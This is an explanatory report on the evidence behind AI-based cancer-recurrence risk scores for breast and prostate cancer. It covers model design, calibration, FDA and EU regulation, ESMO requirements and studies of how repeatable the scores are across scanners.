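# Evidence needed before clinicians act on AI cancer-recurrence risk scores: validation, calibration and human oversight

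## Recurrence-risk scores and the treatment decisions they inform

A recurrence-risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a treated cancer is to return within a set time, usually five or ten years. Doctors have long estimated this risk from the tumour's size, its appearance under the microscope and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. Since the early 2000s they have also had genomic assays, which are laboratory tests of gene activity in the tumour. The newest scores come from artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses a digital image of the tumour, usually along with a few clinical facts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared tools of this kind for prostate cancer in 2025 and for breast cancer in 2026.

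Surgery alone cures many patients with early breast cancer. In others, a few cancer cells have already spread to bone, liver or lung, too few for a scan to show, and nobody can reliably tell at the time of surgery which patients these are. Adjuvant therapy, meaning treatment after surgery to lower the chance of recurrence, can kill those cells or hold them back. Patients who have no remaining cancer cells get no benefit from it but still have the side effects. Clinicians therefore base treatment on the estimated risk of recurrence, which a score can provide.

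Most of the evidence concerns hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative (HR+/HER2−) breast cancer, in which the tumour cells carry hormone receptors and lack excess HER2, a growth-signalling protein. *External validation of precisebreast, a digital prognostic test* (Westenend, Meurs and colleagues, 2025) reports that this type makes up 60–70% of early breast cancers in Europe and the United States. It also reports that 10–30% of patients have a recurrence, with about half of recurrences coming more than five years after diagnosis. Most patients take endocrine therapy (drugs that block or lower oestrogen) for at least five years. The harder choices are whether to add chemotherapy in the first months, a CDK4/6 inhibitor (a drug that stops tumour cells dividing), or further years of endocrine therapy after the first five.

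Many oncologists already order a genomic assay, such as the 21-gene Recurrence Score (Oncotype DX), to help decide whether to give chemotherapy. A researcher who works on one of the AI tools told AJMC (2026) that these assays are expensive, take a long time and use up tissue. An AI tool needs only an image of a slide that the pathology laboratory has already made.

In localised prostate cancer, the score usually comes earlier, from a biopsy taken before any treatment. It estimates the risk that the cancer will spread or cause death within ten years. Artera, a company that sells AI tests for both cancers, markets its prostate test for treatment decisions in low-risk and high-risk patients. Men at low risk may be able to stay on active surveillance, with regular checks and no treatment unless the cancer progresses, while those at high risk may want to add abiraterone, a stronger hormonal drug,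 to standard treatment.

### From a glass slide to a number

A laboratory sets the tumour in paraffin, cuts a thin section and stains it with haematoxylin and eosin, the purple and pink dyes used in routine pathology. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification. *Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication* (Witowski, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how an early version of the tool now sold as Ataraxis Breast RISK analyses the image. One image often exceeds a billion pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so the software discards the blank glass and cuts the tissue into square tiles, 256 pixels on a side, typically 8,000 to 16,000 per slide.

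A large pretrained network then converts each tile into a list of numbers. Witowski and colleagues trained theirs, Kestrel, on 400 million tiles from 45,000 slides of many cancers, without labels for tile contents or patient outcomes. Training adjusts the network until its outputs agree for differently cropped, rotated and blurred versions of the same tile. It also hides parts of a tile and has the network predict the missing features. As a result, tissue that looks alike gets similar lists of numbers.

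Patients' outcomes enter only at the next stage. A smaller model merges the tile lists into one description of the slide, by plain averaging, by taking maximum values, or by a weighted average in which training sets the weights. It then converts the description into a score, *g*. One common way to train this model is the Cox method from survival statistics. Each time a patient *i* recurs, the method compares that patient's score with the scores of all patients *j* who had not recurred before that moment, and charges a penalty of

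log Σⱼ exp(*g*ⱼ − *g*ᵢ).

During training, the penalty shrinks as the score of the patient whose cancer recurs rises above the other patients' scores. Patients who leave follow-up early still count until the day they leave. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. This training therefore ranks patients by risk, and a later step calculates each patient's probability of recurrence.

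A test can combine clinical data with slide features at more than one stage. In their early version, Witowski and colleagues ran a separate model on age, tumour size, nodal status and a few other variables, then averaged its score with the slide-based score. Dantone, Lacsamana and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, describe the commercial version, which feeds slide features and clinical data into the same set of Cox networks. A fitted curve then converts the raw output into a five-year probability of recurrence, and a threshold of 10% separates high risk from low.

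ArteraAI Breast instead bases its percentages on the outcomes of past patients with similar scores. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device describes a raw score, a single cut-off between Low and High, and a report that gives the rates of distant metastasis (return of the cancer in another organ) observed in a validation study. The ten-year rates were 2.8% in the Low group and 16.6% in the High group. An older sample report from Artera for prostate cancer identifies the reference group as 1,236 men treated between 1992 and 2009.

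The cut-offs also deserve some suspicion. Artera chose its cut-off so that each category would contain enough patients for later statistical tests and remain clinically interpretable. Witowski and colleagues set theirs at the 80th percentile of their largest internal training set, partly because that gave statistically significant results there. Neither started from the decision threshold, the risk above which a patient and clinician would choose a treatment. "High" on such a report means high relative to other patients, which may not be high enough to justify chemotherapy.

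### The main tools

| Tool | Reads | Clinical facts used | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArteraAI Prostate | Biopsy slide | None in the authorised version | Distant metastasis and death from prostate cancer, 10 years | Low, intermediate or high |
| ArteraAI Breast | Slide from surgery | Age, tumour size, nodal status | Distant metastasis, 5 and 10 years | Score; low or high |
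| TumorSight Risk | Breast MRI | Pathology and clinical data | Recurrence-free survival, 5 and 10 years | 0–100; low, intermediate or high |
| Ataraxis Breast RISK | Slide | Age, tumour size, nodal status, receptors, tumour type | Recurrence within 5 years | Probability; low or high |
| Caris MI Clarity | Slide | Age, nodal status, type of surgery | Distant recurrence after the first 5 years | Score; low or high |
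| PreciseBreast | Slide | Age, tumour size, stage, nodal status | Recurrence | 0–100; high from 58 |

ArteraAI Prostate was the first of Artera's two tools to reach the US market. Urology Times (2025) reported that it analyses biopsy images together with clinical data. But according to the FDA's summary, the authorised version shows any clinical data a laboratory enters on the report and does not use them to calculate the score. ArteraAI Breast, which followed in 2026, does use clinical data in its score. Artera trained it on data from 8,549 patients in four trials.

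Unlike the other tools, TumorSight Risk, from SimBioSys, needs no slide image. It uses a contrast-enhanced MRI scan, on which the company's earlier software outlines the tumour and surrounding tissue in three dimensions (University of Illinois Research Park, *EnterpriseWorks Startup SimBioSys Receives FDA Clearance*). The risk software models the tumour's shape and surroundings and adds pathology and clinical data. The result should be ready before surgery (OncLive, *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool*, 2026), which could help with decisions about treatment before the operation. However, the score then can't draw on the surgical specimen, which establishes the tumour's size and the number of nodes involved. The FDA cleared the tool for women with stage 1 to 3A HR+/HER2− disease (Attobrah, *FDA Clears AI Tool Using MRI to Gauge Breast Cancer Recurrence*, 2026).

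Ataraxis Breast RISK covers other types of breast cancer besides HR+/HER2−, and a single laboratory in Florida runs it. MI Clarity, from Caris Life Sciences, addresses the narrower question of who should continue endocrine therapy beyond five years. Mamounas, Chen and colleagues built it using data from 2,271 patients in a trial of that choice (*Development and Validation of a Multimodal–Multitask Deep Learning Approach*, 2026). They also trained the model to predict each woman's bone density, which helped it sort patients better. It does not need to make this prediction when in use.

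PreciseBreast, from PreciseDx, measures features a pathologist would recognise. Westenend and colleagues attribute 51% of its score to the image, with about 29 percentage points from how well the tumour still forms glands, 14 from the irregularity of its nuclei and 8 from dividing cells. A clinician can check these features against the slide, which is much harder with Kestrel's lists of numbers.

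New recurrence-risk models continue to appear. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) reported on a model that combines molecular data with the tissue slide and clinical data. In September 2026, ECOG-ACRIN, the group that ran the large TAILORx trial of the 21-gene score, issued the press release *A new AI-powered test offers more accurate prediction of breast cancer recurrence* (2026).

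The fourth column of the table matters most, because a clinician cannot directly compare a 10% risk of distant metastasis within ten years with a 10% risk of any recurrence within five. Some studies use even broader endpoints. Westenend and colleagues tested PreciseBreast against recurrence or death from any cause, and of the 130 events in their Dutch patients, 81 were deaths and only 25 were distant metastases. PreciseBreast uses age as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy in that study may come from identifying older patients, who are more likely to die of any cause.

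### Ranking patients and getting the percentages right

Suppose a trial randomly assigns half its patients to endocrine therapy alone and half to endocrine therapy plus chemotherapy. Scores A and B both sort the patients into the same four equal-sized groups. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Ten-year risk by score A | Ten-year risk by score B | Distant recurrences per 1,000, endocrine therapy alone | Distant recurrences per 1,000, with chemotherapy |
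|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 30 | 21 |
| 2 | 6% | 12% | 60 | 42 |
| 3 | 12% | 24% | 120 | 84 |
| 4 | 24% | 48% | 240 | 168 |

Both scores are **prognostic**, meaning they estimate how a patient is likely to fare under a given treatment. Among patients on endocrine therapy alone, recurrences rise from 30 to 240 as either score increases.

**Discrimination** is how well a score ranks patients who recur above those who do not. The usual measure is the C-index. Among pairs of patients in which it is known who recurred first, it is the proportion in which that patient had the higher score; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the endocrine-only column, the C-index is about 0.72 for both A and B, ignoring the timing of recurrences and counting ties as half. Results for real tools are similar. Witowski and colleagues report 0.71 across five sets of patients, and Westenend and colleagues also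 report 0.71. A C-index that looks middling can therefore accompany an eightfold difference in risk between the bottom and top quarters, which is easily large enough to act on.

A score can rank patients well and still give badly wrong percentages. **Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and the recurrence rates later observed. Score A's predictions match those rates exactly. Score B doubles every patient's risk, but this doesn't change the C-index because the patients stay in the same order. Conversely, a score that gave every patient 11.25%, the average of the four groups, would match the overall recurrence rate exactly but could not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

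A **predictive** score indicates whether a patient will benefit more from one treatment than from another. In the table, chemotherapy prevents 30% of recurrences in every group, so neither score identifies patients in whom the drugs work better. If chemotherapy had prevented no recurrences in groups 1 to 3 and half of those in group 4, both scores would be predictive as well as prognostic. Showing that a score is predictive requires comparing patients who received the treatment with patients who did not, preferably in a randomised trial. Statisticians look for an "interaction", a difference in the treatment's effect between patients with high and low scores.

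Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026) gives both a prognostic and a predictive result for prostate cancer. The first is the ten-year risk of metastasis, and the second is whether the patient is positive or negative for benefit from adding short-term hormone therapy to radiation. In a validation study, 68% of men were negative. The distinction is less clear for breast cancer. The FDA's summary describes ArteraAI Breast as an aid to "prognostic risk-based decisions", while Artera's website says that its breast test predicts which node-negative patients aged 50 or older will benefit from chemotherapy. Artera (2025) reported supporting evidence from an older randomised trial, in which chemotherapy cut distant metastasis by 52% among high-risk patients aged 50 and over but gave no additional benefit to low-risk patients of the same age. Still, a clinician could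 get different ideas of what the test can do from the clearance and from the website. Witowski and colleagues are more cautious about their own test, which they expect to prove predictive but state that they neither trained on treatment effects nor tested for them.

### From risk to expected benefit

A score that is only prognostic can still guide treatment, through a simple product:

absolute benefit = risk without the treatment × relative reduction from the treatment.

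Assume that chemotherapy cuts distant recurrence by 30%, whatever the patient's risk. At the 2.8% ten-year risk of Artera's Low group, the gain is 0.3 × 2.8, or about 0.8 percentage points. At the 16.6% of its High group the gain is about 5 points. Doctors would have to treat roughly 120 patients of the first sort to spare one a distant metastasis, and about 20 of the second. (If the 30% is a reduction in the hazard, the moment-to-moment rate that trials usually report, the larger gain comes to 4.7 points.)

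Mamounas and colleagues compared five more years of letrozole, an endocrine drug, with placebo in the trial they had used to build MI Clarity. Letrozole reduced the hazard of distant recurrence by similar proportions in both risk groups, 39% in high-risk patients and 34% in low-risk patients, though the low-risk estimate was very uncertain. The absolute benefit over ten years was 4.09 percentage points for high-risk patients and 0.49 for low-risk patients. There was no significant interaction between risk group and treatment overall (P = 0.817), though there was one in a subgroup of mastectomy patients. On these data, MI Clarity is a prognostic score that can help clinicians estimate who stands to gain more from treatment, but nobody has yet shown that letrozole has a larger relative effect in the women it classifies as high risk.

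The expected gain from a treatment should be calculated from the risk without that treatment. Artera's 16.6% doesn't meet this requirement, because 196 of the 444 high-risk patients behind it had received chemotherapy. The FDA's summary gives a risk of 12.4% for the 210 who had endocrine therapy only, which lowers the expected gain to 3.7 points at the same 30% reduction. The 12.4% may well be too low, since doctors had presumably chosen not to give chemotherapy to the women who looked safest. Its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 7.8% to 19.4%, which corresponds to a gain of 2.3 to 5.8 points.

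When chemotherapy reduces recurrence risk by a fixed proportion, an error in a patient's estimated risk causes a proportional error in her expected benefit. Suppose chemotherapy reduces the risk by 30%, and a patient would accept it only if it lowered her risk by at least 3 percentage points. She would then choose treatment if her risk were 10% or higher. If her true risk is 8.3% but a miscalibrated score estimates it at 16.6%, she expects a benefit of about 5 points instead of 2.5 and accepts a treatment she would have declined with an accurate score.

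A risk estimate that is too high can lead to overtreatment, in which a patient receives treatment they didn't need. Chemotherapy commonly causes months of fatigue, hair loss and a raised risk of infection. Some patients also have lasting nerve damage or early menopause, and a few develop heart damage or leukaemia. Extra years of letrozole can cause joint pain and thinner bones, and hormone therapy for prostate cancer can cause hot flushes, lost libido and muscle loss. An estimate that is too low can lead to undertreatment, in which a patient forgoes a treatment that would have prevented a recurrence. Once breast cancer has spread to another organ, doctors can usually control it for a time but seldom cure it. The FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate lists both overestimates and underestimates of risk among the device's probable harms, since either can lead to the wrong care.

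Even with a perfectly calibrated score, many women would have chemotherapy that makes no difference to whether their cancer spreads. If 1,000 women at 2.8% risk have chemotherapy, and assuming it cuts the risk of distant metastasis by 30%, 972 would have stayed free of metastasis anyway, about 20 develop it despite treatment, and 8 are spared. Among 1,000 "high-risk" women at 16.6%, 834 would have stayed free of it anyway, 116 develop it despite treatment, and 50 are spared, so 95 in every 100 don't benefit in this way. A doctor cannot tell from a single patient which of these groups she belonged to, because a woman who stays well after chemotherapy may never have needed it, and one whose cancer returns without it might have relapsed even with it.

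## What regulators and oncology bodies ask for

Clinicians can judge a score only from studies of many patients. Regulators decide which studies a company must complete before it may sell a score. Medical societies then advise clinicians on whether to use it, and they can ask for stronger evidence than regulators require.

### The FDA's special controls

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A class I device, such as a tongue depressor, only has to meet general rules on matters like manufacturing and labelling. A class II device must also meet "special controls" that the FDA writes for its type. A class III device needs premarket approval, and to get it the company must show that its own product is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial.

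Until 2025, no FDA device type covered software that estimates a cancer patient's prognosis from an image. The nearest one, in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, covers software that draws a pathologist's attention to particular areas of a slide. Artera therefore used the De Novo route, in which a company asks the FDA to create a new device type because nothing comparable is on the market. The FDA (2025) granted the request for ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July and put the new type in class II. The type covers prescription software that analyses digital images to estimate risk in people already diagnosed with any type of cancer.

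Some of the special controls require the company to state on the label which images and specimens the software accepts, how to interpret the output, who should use the software and what training they need. The company must also warn users to combine the result with a complete standard-of-care evaluation. It must describe when the software may perform badly, for example on poor images or in certain groups of patients, and disclose any limitations in the development data.

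The other controls concern evidence. The company must describe its datasets, and the training data must reflect real use by covering several sites, a range of patients and some difficult cases. The company must also show that the software gives consistent results on repeated runs. It must supply clinical data from patients like those the test is intended for who were not involved in its development, with a separate analysis for "relevant population groups".

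These requirements are sensible but loose. The FDA set no minimum accuracy, number of patients or subgroup size. When it reviewed the prostate tool, it accepted a subgroup of 72 African American men but advised caution about their risk estimates. It also does not require a comparison with what doctors already use, such as tumour grade or a genomic assay, so a score could meet every control and still add little to the pathology report.

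The controls also list no measure of calibration, even though these devices report percentages. An FDA reviewer could still ask for one, since "clinical performance" is broad enough to include it. However, the FDA's summary for ArteraAI Breast includes no calibration statistic. The tool's percentages come from its own validation study, so they necessarily match the patients in that study. Checking whether the percentages hold elsewhere would require testing them in a different group of patients.

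The list also does not include proof that patients do better. In the prostate review, the FDA based its finding of probable benefit on how well the categories separated patients. Within ten years, 28.1% of the High group and 3.3% of the Low group had distant metastasis, compared with 8.1% overall. The agency reasoned that better estimates help physicians make more informed decisions and "may help" reduce overtreatment and undertreatment. This reasoning is plausible, but the FDA did not require a study in which some doctors used the score and others did not. Artera's submission contained no specific information on patients' perspectives.

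### From prostate to breast by the predicate route

Once a device type exists, later products can use a quicker route, the 510(k) notification. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

Artera named its own prostate tool as the predicate for ArteraAI Breast. The FDA received the notification on 19 December 2025 and cleared the device on 4 May 2026. When comparing the two tools, the FDA listed three differences: the type of cancer, the number of risk groups and the breast tool's use of surgical specimens instead of biopsies. It listed the breast tool's clinical inputs under "similarities", even though the authorised prostate tool uses none.

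The accuracy of a prostate cancer test is no guide to the accuracy of a breast cancer test, and the FDA didn't treat it as one when it accepted Artera's prostate tool as the predicate for its breast tool. Artera still had to supply a repeatability study and a clinical study in breast cancer patients. The predicate mattered because it determined what kind of evidence was sufficient. The prostate tool had reached the market without a trial of patient outcomes, so the breast tool could do the same, and later tools can too. Artera described the prostate decision as opening a category for future risk tools. OncLive reports that TumorSight Risk, the MRI-based score, was also cleared through a 510(k).

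### The ESMO framework

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published a more detailed set of requirements, *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, in the March 2026 issue of *Annals of Oncology*. Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously over several rounds until their views settle. The 37 panellists included oncologists, pathologists, radiologists, statisticians, ethicists and a patient advocate. The panel held four rounds, the last after peer review, and counted a statement as agreed when at least 75% supported it.

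The requirements are organised expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether tools that meet them are better for patients than tools that don't. Some panellists declared ties to companies that make AI pathology software, including Paige, Mindpeak and Aignostics.

The panel divided AI biomarkers into classes, with different minimum evidence for each.

| EBAI class | What the software does | Minimum evidence |
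|---|---|---|
| A | Measures an established marker from the material a human would use, such as HER2 staining | Agreement with at least two experts, blinded to the software and to each other |
| B | Infers a known marker from other material, such as a gene mutation from an ordinary slide | Comparison with the standard test |
| C1 | Estimates prognosis, having learned directly from patients' outcomes | Retrospective study using good trial or routine-care data, with comparison against several validated prognostic markers |
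| C2 | Predicts who will benefit from a treatment | Comparison of at least two treatment groups, or with a validated predictive marker; a prospective trial if the treatment is new |

A recurrence-risk score belongs in C1, or in C2 if its maker claims that it identifies the patients in whom chemotherapy or hormone therapy works. The main requirement C1 adds to the FDA's list is a comparison with existing markers. This is useful because a clinician who already has a tumour grade and a genomic assay wants to know what the new score adds.

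The C2 rules are weakest for older treatments such as chemotherapy and hormone therapy, where recurrence scores need them most. The panel agreed on prospective trials for tests that select patients for a new drug, but for these older treatments only a majority, short of consensus, thought that prospective validation might be needed. Benedikt Westphalen, who chairs one of the two ESMO task forces behind the framework, wants stricter evidence. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers*, he calls for the highest level of evidence for C2, ideally from randomised trials, and says that routine-care data should never replace data collected prospectively. His position seems the safer one for a test that may lead a patient to decline chemotherapy. However, a locked model applied to stored slides from an old randomised trial can still provide good evidence, because the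 patients were assigned their treatment at random, no matter when the software read the slides.

On calibration, Aldea and colleagues are much more specific than the FDA. They ask researchers to plot predicted against observed risk and to report three numbers:

- the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme;
- the calibration intercept, which is 0 when the predictions are neither too high nor too low on average;
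- the ratio of observed to expected events, which should be close to 1.

Score B in the earlier invented example, which doubled every patient's risk, would have an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.5 despite its respectable C-index. The panel set no acceptable range for the ratio, so a company that reported 0.5 would still meet the reporting requirement.

The panel also wanted validation data with no overlap in patients, sources or collection methods with the training data. The patients should be "contemporary" and comparable to those whom doctors now treat. Applied strictly, that would rule out much of the data developers rely on. For example, the reference group in Artera's older prostate report goes back to 1992. It is hard to get long follow-up on contemporary patients, because anyone with ten years of follow-up started treatment at least ten years ago.

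The panel rated fairness as recommended rather than essential because, it said, early evaluations may not always address it. It defined fairness as freedom from bias by race, sex or income within a single cohort. The panel did rate generalisability as essential, including across populations, so developers can't ignore fairness altogether. The FDA's written requirements are stricter because they call for a subgroup analysis from everyone.

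### Why clearance is not enough

Aldea and colleagues regard regulatory clearance as necessary but not sufficient. They note that more than 40% of FDA-authorised AI devices lacked clinical validation data in 2024. That figure covers all AI devices, whereas the new prognostic type does require clinical data. Aldea and colleagues also want "demonstrated clinical utility" and evidence that the tool fits into a hospital's workflow before it is used routinely.

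That demand is in some tension with the minimum evidence for C1. A retrospective study can show that a score would have ranked past patients well, but not that using it led to better care, because nobody used it. The panel recommends decision curve analysis, which estimates whether treating by the score would beat treating everyone or no one at a given decision threshold. The estimate is useful, but it assumes how people would act on the score. A strict reader of the framework would conclude that a C1 score with only retrospective data has met the validation requirement but is still not ready for the clinic.

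The panel wants continuous automated monitoring after adoption, with alerts when accuracy falls or the data change. Fithian's *European Framework Aims to Provide Guidance* reports that Mihaela Aldea repeated the point at a lung cancer congress in March 2026 and added that doctors and developers need to share responsibility for errors. The FDA's special controls don't require such monitoring. Artera has to report adverse events like any device maker, but a wrong risk estimate is unlikely to be reported as one, because if a low-risk patient's cancer comes back after seven years, her doctors will probably attribute it to bad luck.

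Aldea and colleagues also assumed that the United States would regulate class C software as class III, but the FDA had already chosen class II for ArteraAI Prostate when the paper appeared online in November 2025. The mismatch reflects a disagreement about how doctors use these scores. The paper describes class C markers as ones that "directly influence high-stakes clinical decisions", while the FDA thought the prostate results were "unlikely to be the only factor considered". Both can be true, since a score may be one of several factors and still change the decision. The case for class II becomes weaker if doctors follow the scores closely.

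The FDA is still moving away from class III, its highest-risk category. *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports a proposal to move the tissue tests used to decide who gets a targeted cancer drug to a lower class. A company's filing fee would drop from $636,732 to $28,653. These tests guide treatment more directly than a recurrence score does.

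### Laboratory-developed tests

A company can also sell a score in the United States without FDA clearance as a laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs and runs on site. Ataraxis Breast RISK reached patients this way. The main federal rules for these tests are the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which require the laboratory to establish that its test is accurate and repeatable as a measurement. The laboratory doesn't have to show that the result predicts anything about the patient, although New York State reviews such evidence before a laboratory may test its residents.

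In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for laboratory-developed tests over four years. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, holding that the tests are professional services, not devices, and the FDA formally withdrew it that September. The government has since invited comments on the CLIA rules for laboratories. In its reply, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which had sued to stop the FDA's rule, agreed that only clinically valid tests should reach patients. It credited CLIA, accreditation and staff certification with keeping tests safe and effective. That leaves much of the judgement about clinical validity to the laboratories that sell the tests.

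Artera uses both routes, under confusingly similar names. The FDA authorised its ArteraAI Prostate software, which gives a prognosis. The ArteraAI Prostate *Test*, which Artera runs at its laboratory in Jacksonville, Florida, also predicts who benefits from hormone therapy. A blog's collection of the company's documents, *(Superceded, Too Long) Artera AI Prostate Test (Documents, Links)* (2026), cites a disclaimer in the 2024 patient guide that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved the test. Doctors therefore receive its predictions of treatment benefit without FDA review, even though these need stronger evidence than a prognosis does.

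Hospitals that build models for their own patients raise a similar problem. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating it as a commercial device or leaving it unregulated (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

### European law

The European Union regulates scores based on slides under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), because slides hold tissue from the patient's body, and scores based on MRI scans under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). Either way, the maker needs a CE mark, and an independent "notified body" normally has to check the evidence first for software of this kind. Artera (2026) reports that it recently obtained CE marking, including for its prostate biopsy test.

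Aldea and colleagues place their class C in the IVDR's highest risk class, D, citing rules 1 and 2 of its classification annex. This looks like a mistake, because those rules cover transmissible infections and blood and tissue typing. Tests that select patients for a particular drug are one level down, in the IVDR's own class C, along with tests for diagnosing or staging cancer, and a recurrence score most likely belongs there too. An MRI-based score could be classified more strictly under the MDR, whose rule 11 puts software in the top class if a decision based on its output could lead to death or irreversible harm.

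Under the IVDR, the maker must show that the marker is linked to the disease, that the test measures it reliably and that results correspond to patients' clinical condition. It must also keep collecting performance data after launch. The regulation lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as examples of clinical performance, but no measure of calibration for predicted risks. Much like the FDA, European lawmakers treated accurate information as the benefit of a diagnostic test, because the patient's outcome depends on what treatment follows.

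The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that must be assessed by a notified body, including representative training data, checks for bias, record-keeping and human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Makers of recurrence scores don't yet have to comply under either date.

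### Guidelines and research standards

Clinicians' daily choices probably depend more on treatment guidelines than on device law, particularly in the United States, where insurers often follow the guidelines. The most widely used guidelines come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. According to Aldea and colleagues, the ArteraAI Prostate Test was the first AI-based predictive biomarker to enter NCCN guidelines, after validation in a randomised trial of short-term hormone therapy. The NCCN listed the laboratory-developed version for a use that the FDA has not reviewed, so a guideline listing and FDA clearance can't substitute for each other.

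Breast cancer guidelines have set a high standard of evidence. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) last revised its full guideline on biomarkers for adjuvant therapy in 2022, before these AI tools reached the market. It recommends several genomic assays for defined groups of patients and makes no recommendation on AI scores. ASCO recommends the 21-gene score partly because of large randomised trials in which the result determined treatment. An AI score intended to replace it will be compared against that evidence, whatever the FDA requires.

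Guideline panels depend on published studies, and TRIPOD+AI is one of two tools that help them judge those studies. It is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers who follow it report how they selected patients, handled missing data, and assessed discrimination and calibration, as well as how the model performed in key subgroups. These details can help readers spot a poor model, though reporting them doesn't improve the model itself.

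PROBAST+AI, published by Karel Moons and colleagues in 2025, is a tool for people assessing studies of prediction models. They answer set questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, then rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A study that dropped patients with short follow-up, or used the same patients to choose and test its cut-off, should be rated as having a high risk of bias.

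Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI is legally binding. Journals can require a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist, and guideline panels can give less weight to a study rated at high risk of bias on PROBAST+AI. Neither tool has any effect on a company that sells its score without publishing a study.

The table compares the main requirements for a purely prognostic score. PROBAST+AI is absent because it rates studies and does not prescribe their content.

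| Evidence | FDA class II controls | CLIA | EU IVDR | EBAI class C1 | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Required | Required | Required | Consistent results across scanners and laboratories | No separate item |
| External validation | Independent, representative dataset | Not required | Clinical performance data | Fully independent dataset | Report if done |
| Calibration | Not named | Not required | Not named | Plot and statistics; no pass mark | Report |
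| Subgroups | Analysis required; no minimum size | Not required | Data must represent intended patients | Generalisability essential; fairness recommended | Report for key groups |
| Clinical utility | Not required | Not required | Accurate information counts as benefit | Required before routine use; no study design set | Report if assessed |
| Monitoring in use | Adverse-event reports under general rules | Laboratory quality checks | Performance follow-up | Continuous and automated | Not covered |

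## Laboratory repeatability studies

A recurrence-risk score is only useful if the same tumour gets nearly the same score every time. This is hard to guarantee because the software works from an image of one thin slice of the tumour. Another laboratory might take the slice from a different part of the tumour, cut it thicker, stain it darker or use a different scanner. These differences don't alter the patient's risk, so any change they cause in the score is error.

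Researchers measure the error by repeating some of these steps and holding the rest fixed. Companies have mostly repeated the scanning, which is the easiest to repeat. Academic groups have repeated more of the steps, but not with the commercial tools.

### Rescanning the same slides

Artera tested the precision of ArteraAI Breast on slides from 50 patients, 34 with no cancer in the lymph nodes and 16 with a few affected nodes. The FDA's summary gives the results for every sample. Artera deliberately included six samples close to the cut-off. At each of three US laboratories, one operator scanned every slide once a day on five non-consecutive days, on both a Philips Ultra Fast scanner and a Leica Aperio GT450 DX. This produced 15 scans per sample on each scanner model, or 1,500 in all.

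For 45 of the 50 samples, all 30 scans gave the same category. The other five had scores near the cut-off of 30 on at least one scanner.

| Sample | Philips: mean score | Philips: results | Leica: mean score | Leica: results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.4 | 8 low, 7 high | 33.6 | 15 high |
| 26 | 31.6 | 2 low, 13 high | 28.3 | 15 low |
| 27 | 33.3 | 1 low, 14 high | 29.3 | 15 low |
| 28 | 36.1 | 15 high | 31.4 | 3 low, 12 high |
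| 30 | 39.7 | 15 high | 31.0 | 6 low, 9 high |

On the Philips scanner, 53% of scans of sample 25 were low and 47% were high. The results differed mainly by laboratory. The second laboratory got "low" on all five days and the third got "high" on all five, while the first got three lows and two highs. A doctor at the third laboratory who doubted the result and asked for a rescan would have got "high" again, and might have found that reassuring.

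The difference between laboratories' scores could change a patient's treatment. In Artera's validation study, patients who scored between 25 and 30 had a 3.5% risk of distant metastasis within ten years, compared with 13.1% for those who scored between 30 and 50. If chemotherapy cuts that risk by 30%, the expected benefit is about 1 percentage point in the first group and 4 in the second. If two laboratories scored the same slide on either side of 30, a patient who wanted a benefit of at least 3 points would decline chemotherapy based on one result and accept it based on the other.

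Changing scanners also changed the usual category for samples 25, 26 and 27. Scores were higher on the Philips than on the Leica for 39 of the 50 samples, and the Philips scores averaged 1.4 points higher across all 50. Sample 30 scored 39.7 on the Philips and 31.0 on the Leica. The FDA's summary gives precision separately for each scanner, so its headline figures don't include this difference.

Artera chose some samples because they were borderline, so five out of 50 is not an estimate of how often patients' results would change. The study also did not test the effects of cutting or staining, because the laboratories scanned existing slides. The FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate describes a similar study of 52 biopsy samples, on the Philips scanner only.

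### Why small variation still flips categories

Precision studies usually report a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of repeated scores divided by their mean. (The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical repeat falls from the average.) For ArteraAI Breast, the total CV of individual samples ranged from 0.4% to 8.4% on the Philips scanner and from 0.4% to 4.7% on the Leica. These are small numbers, but they don't tell a clinician how likely a category is to change. For that, one needs the distance between the score and the cut-off, measured in standard deviations:

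*z* = |mean score − cut-off| / standard deviation.

If repeated scores follow a bell curve, a sample with *z* = 2 falls on the wrong side of the cut-off about 2% of the time. This rises to 16% at *z* = 1 and approaches 50% as *z* approaches 0.

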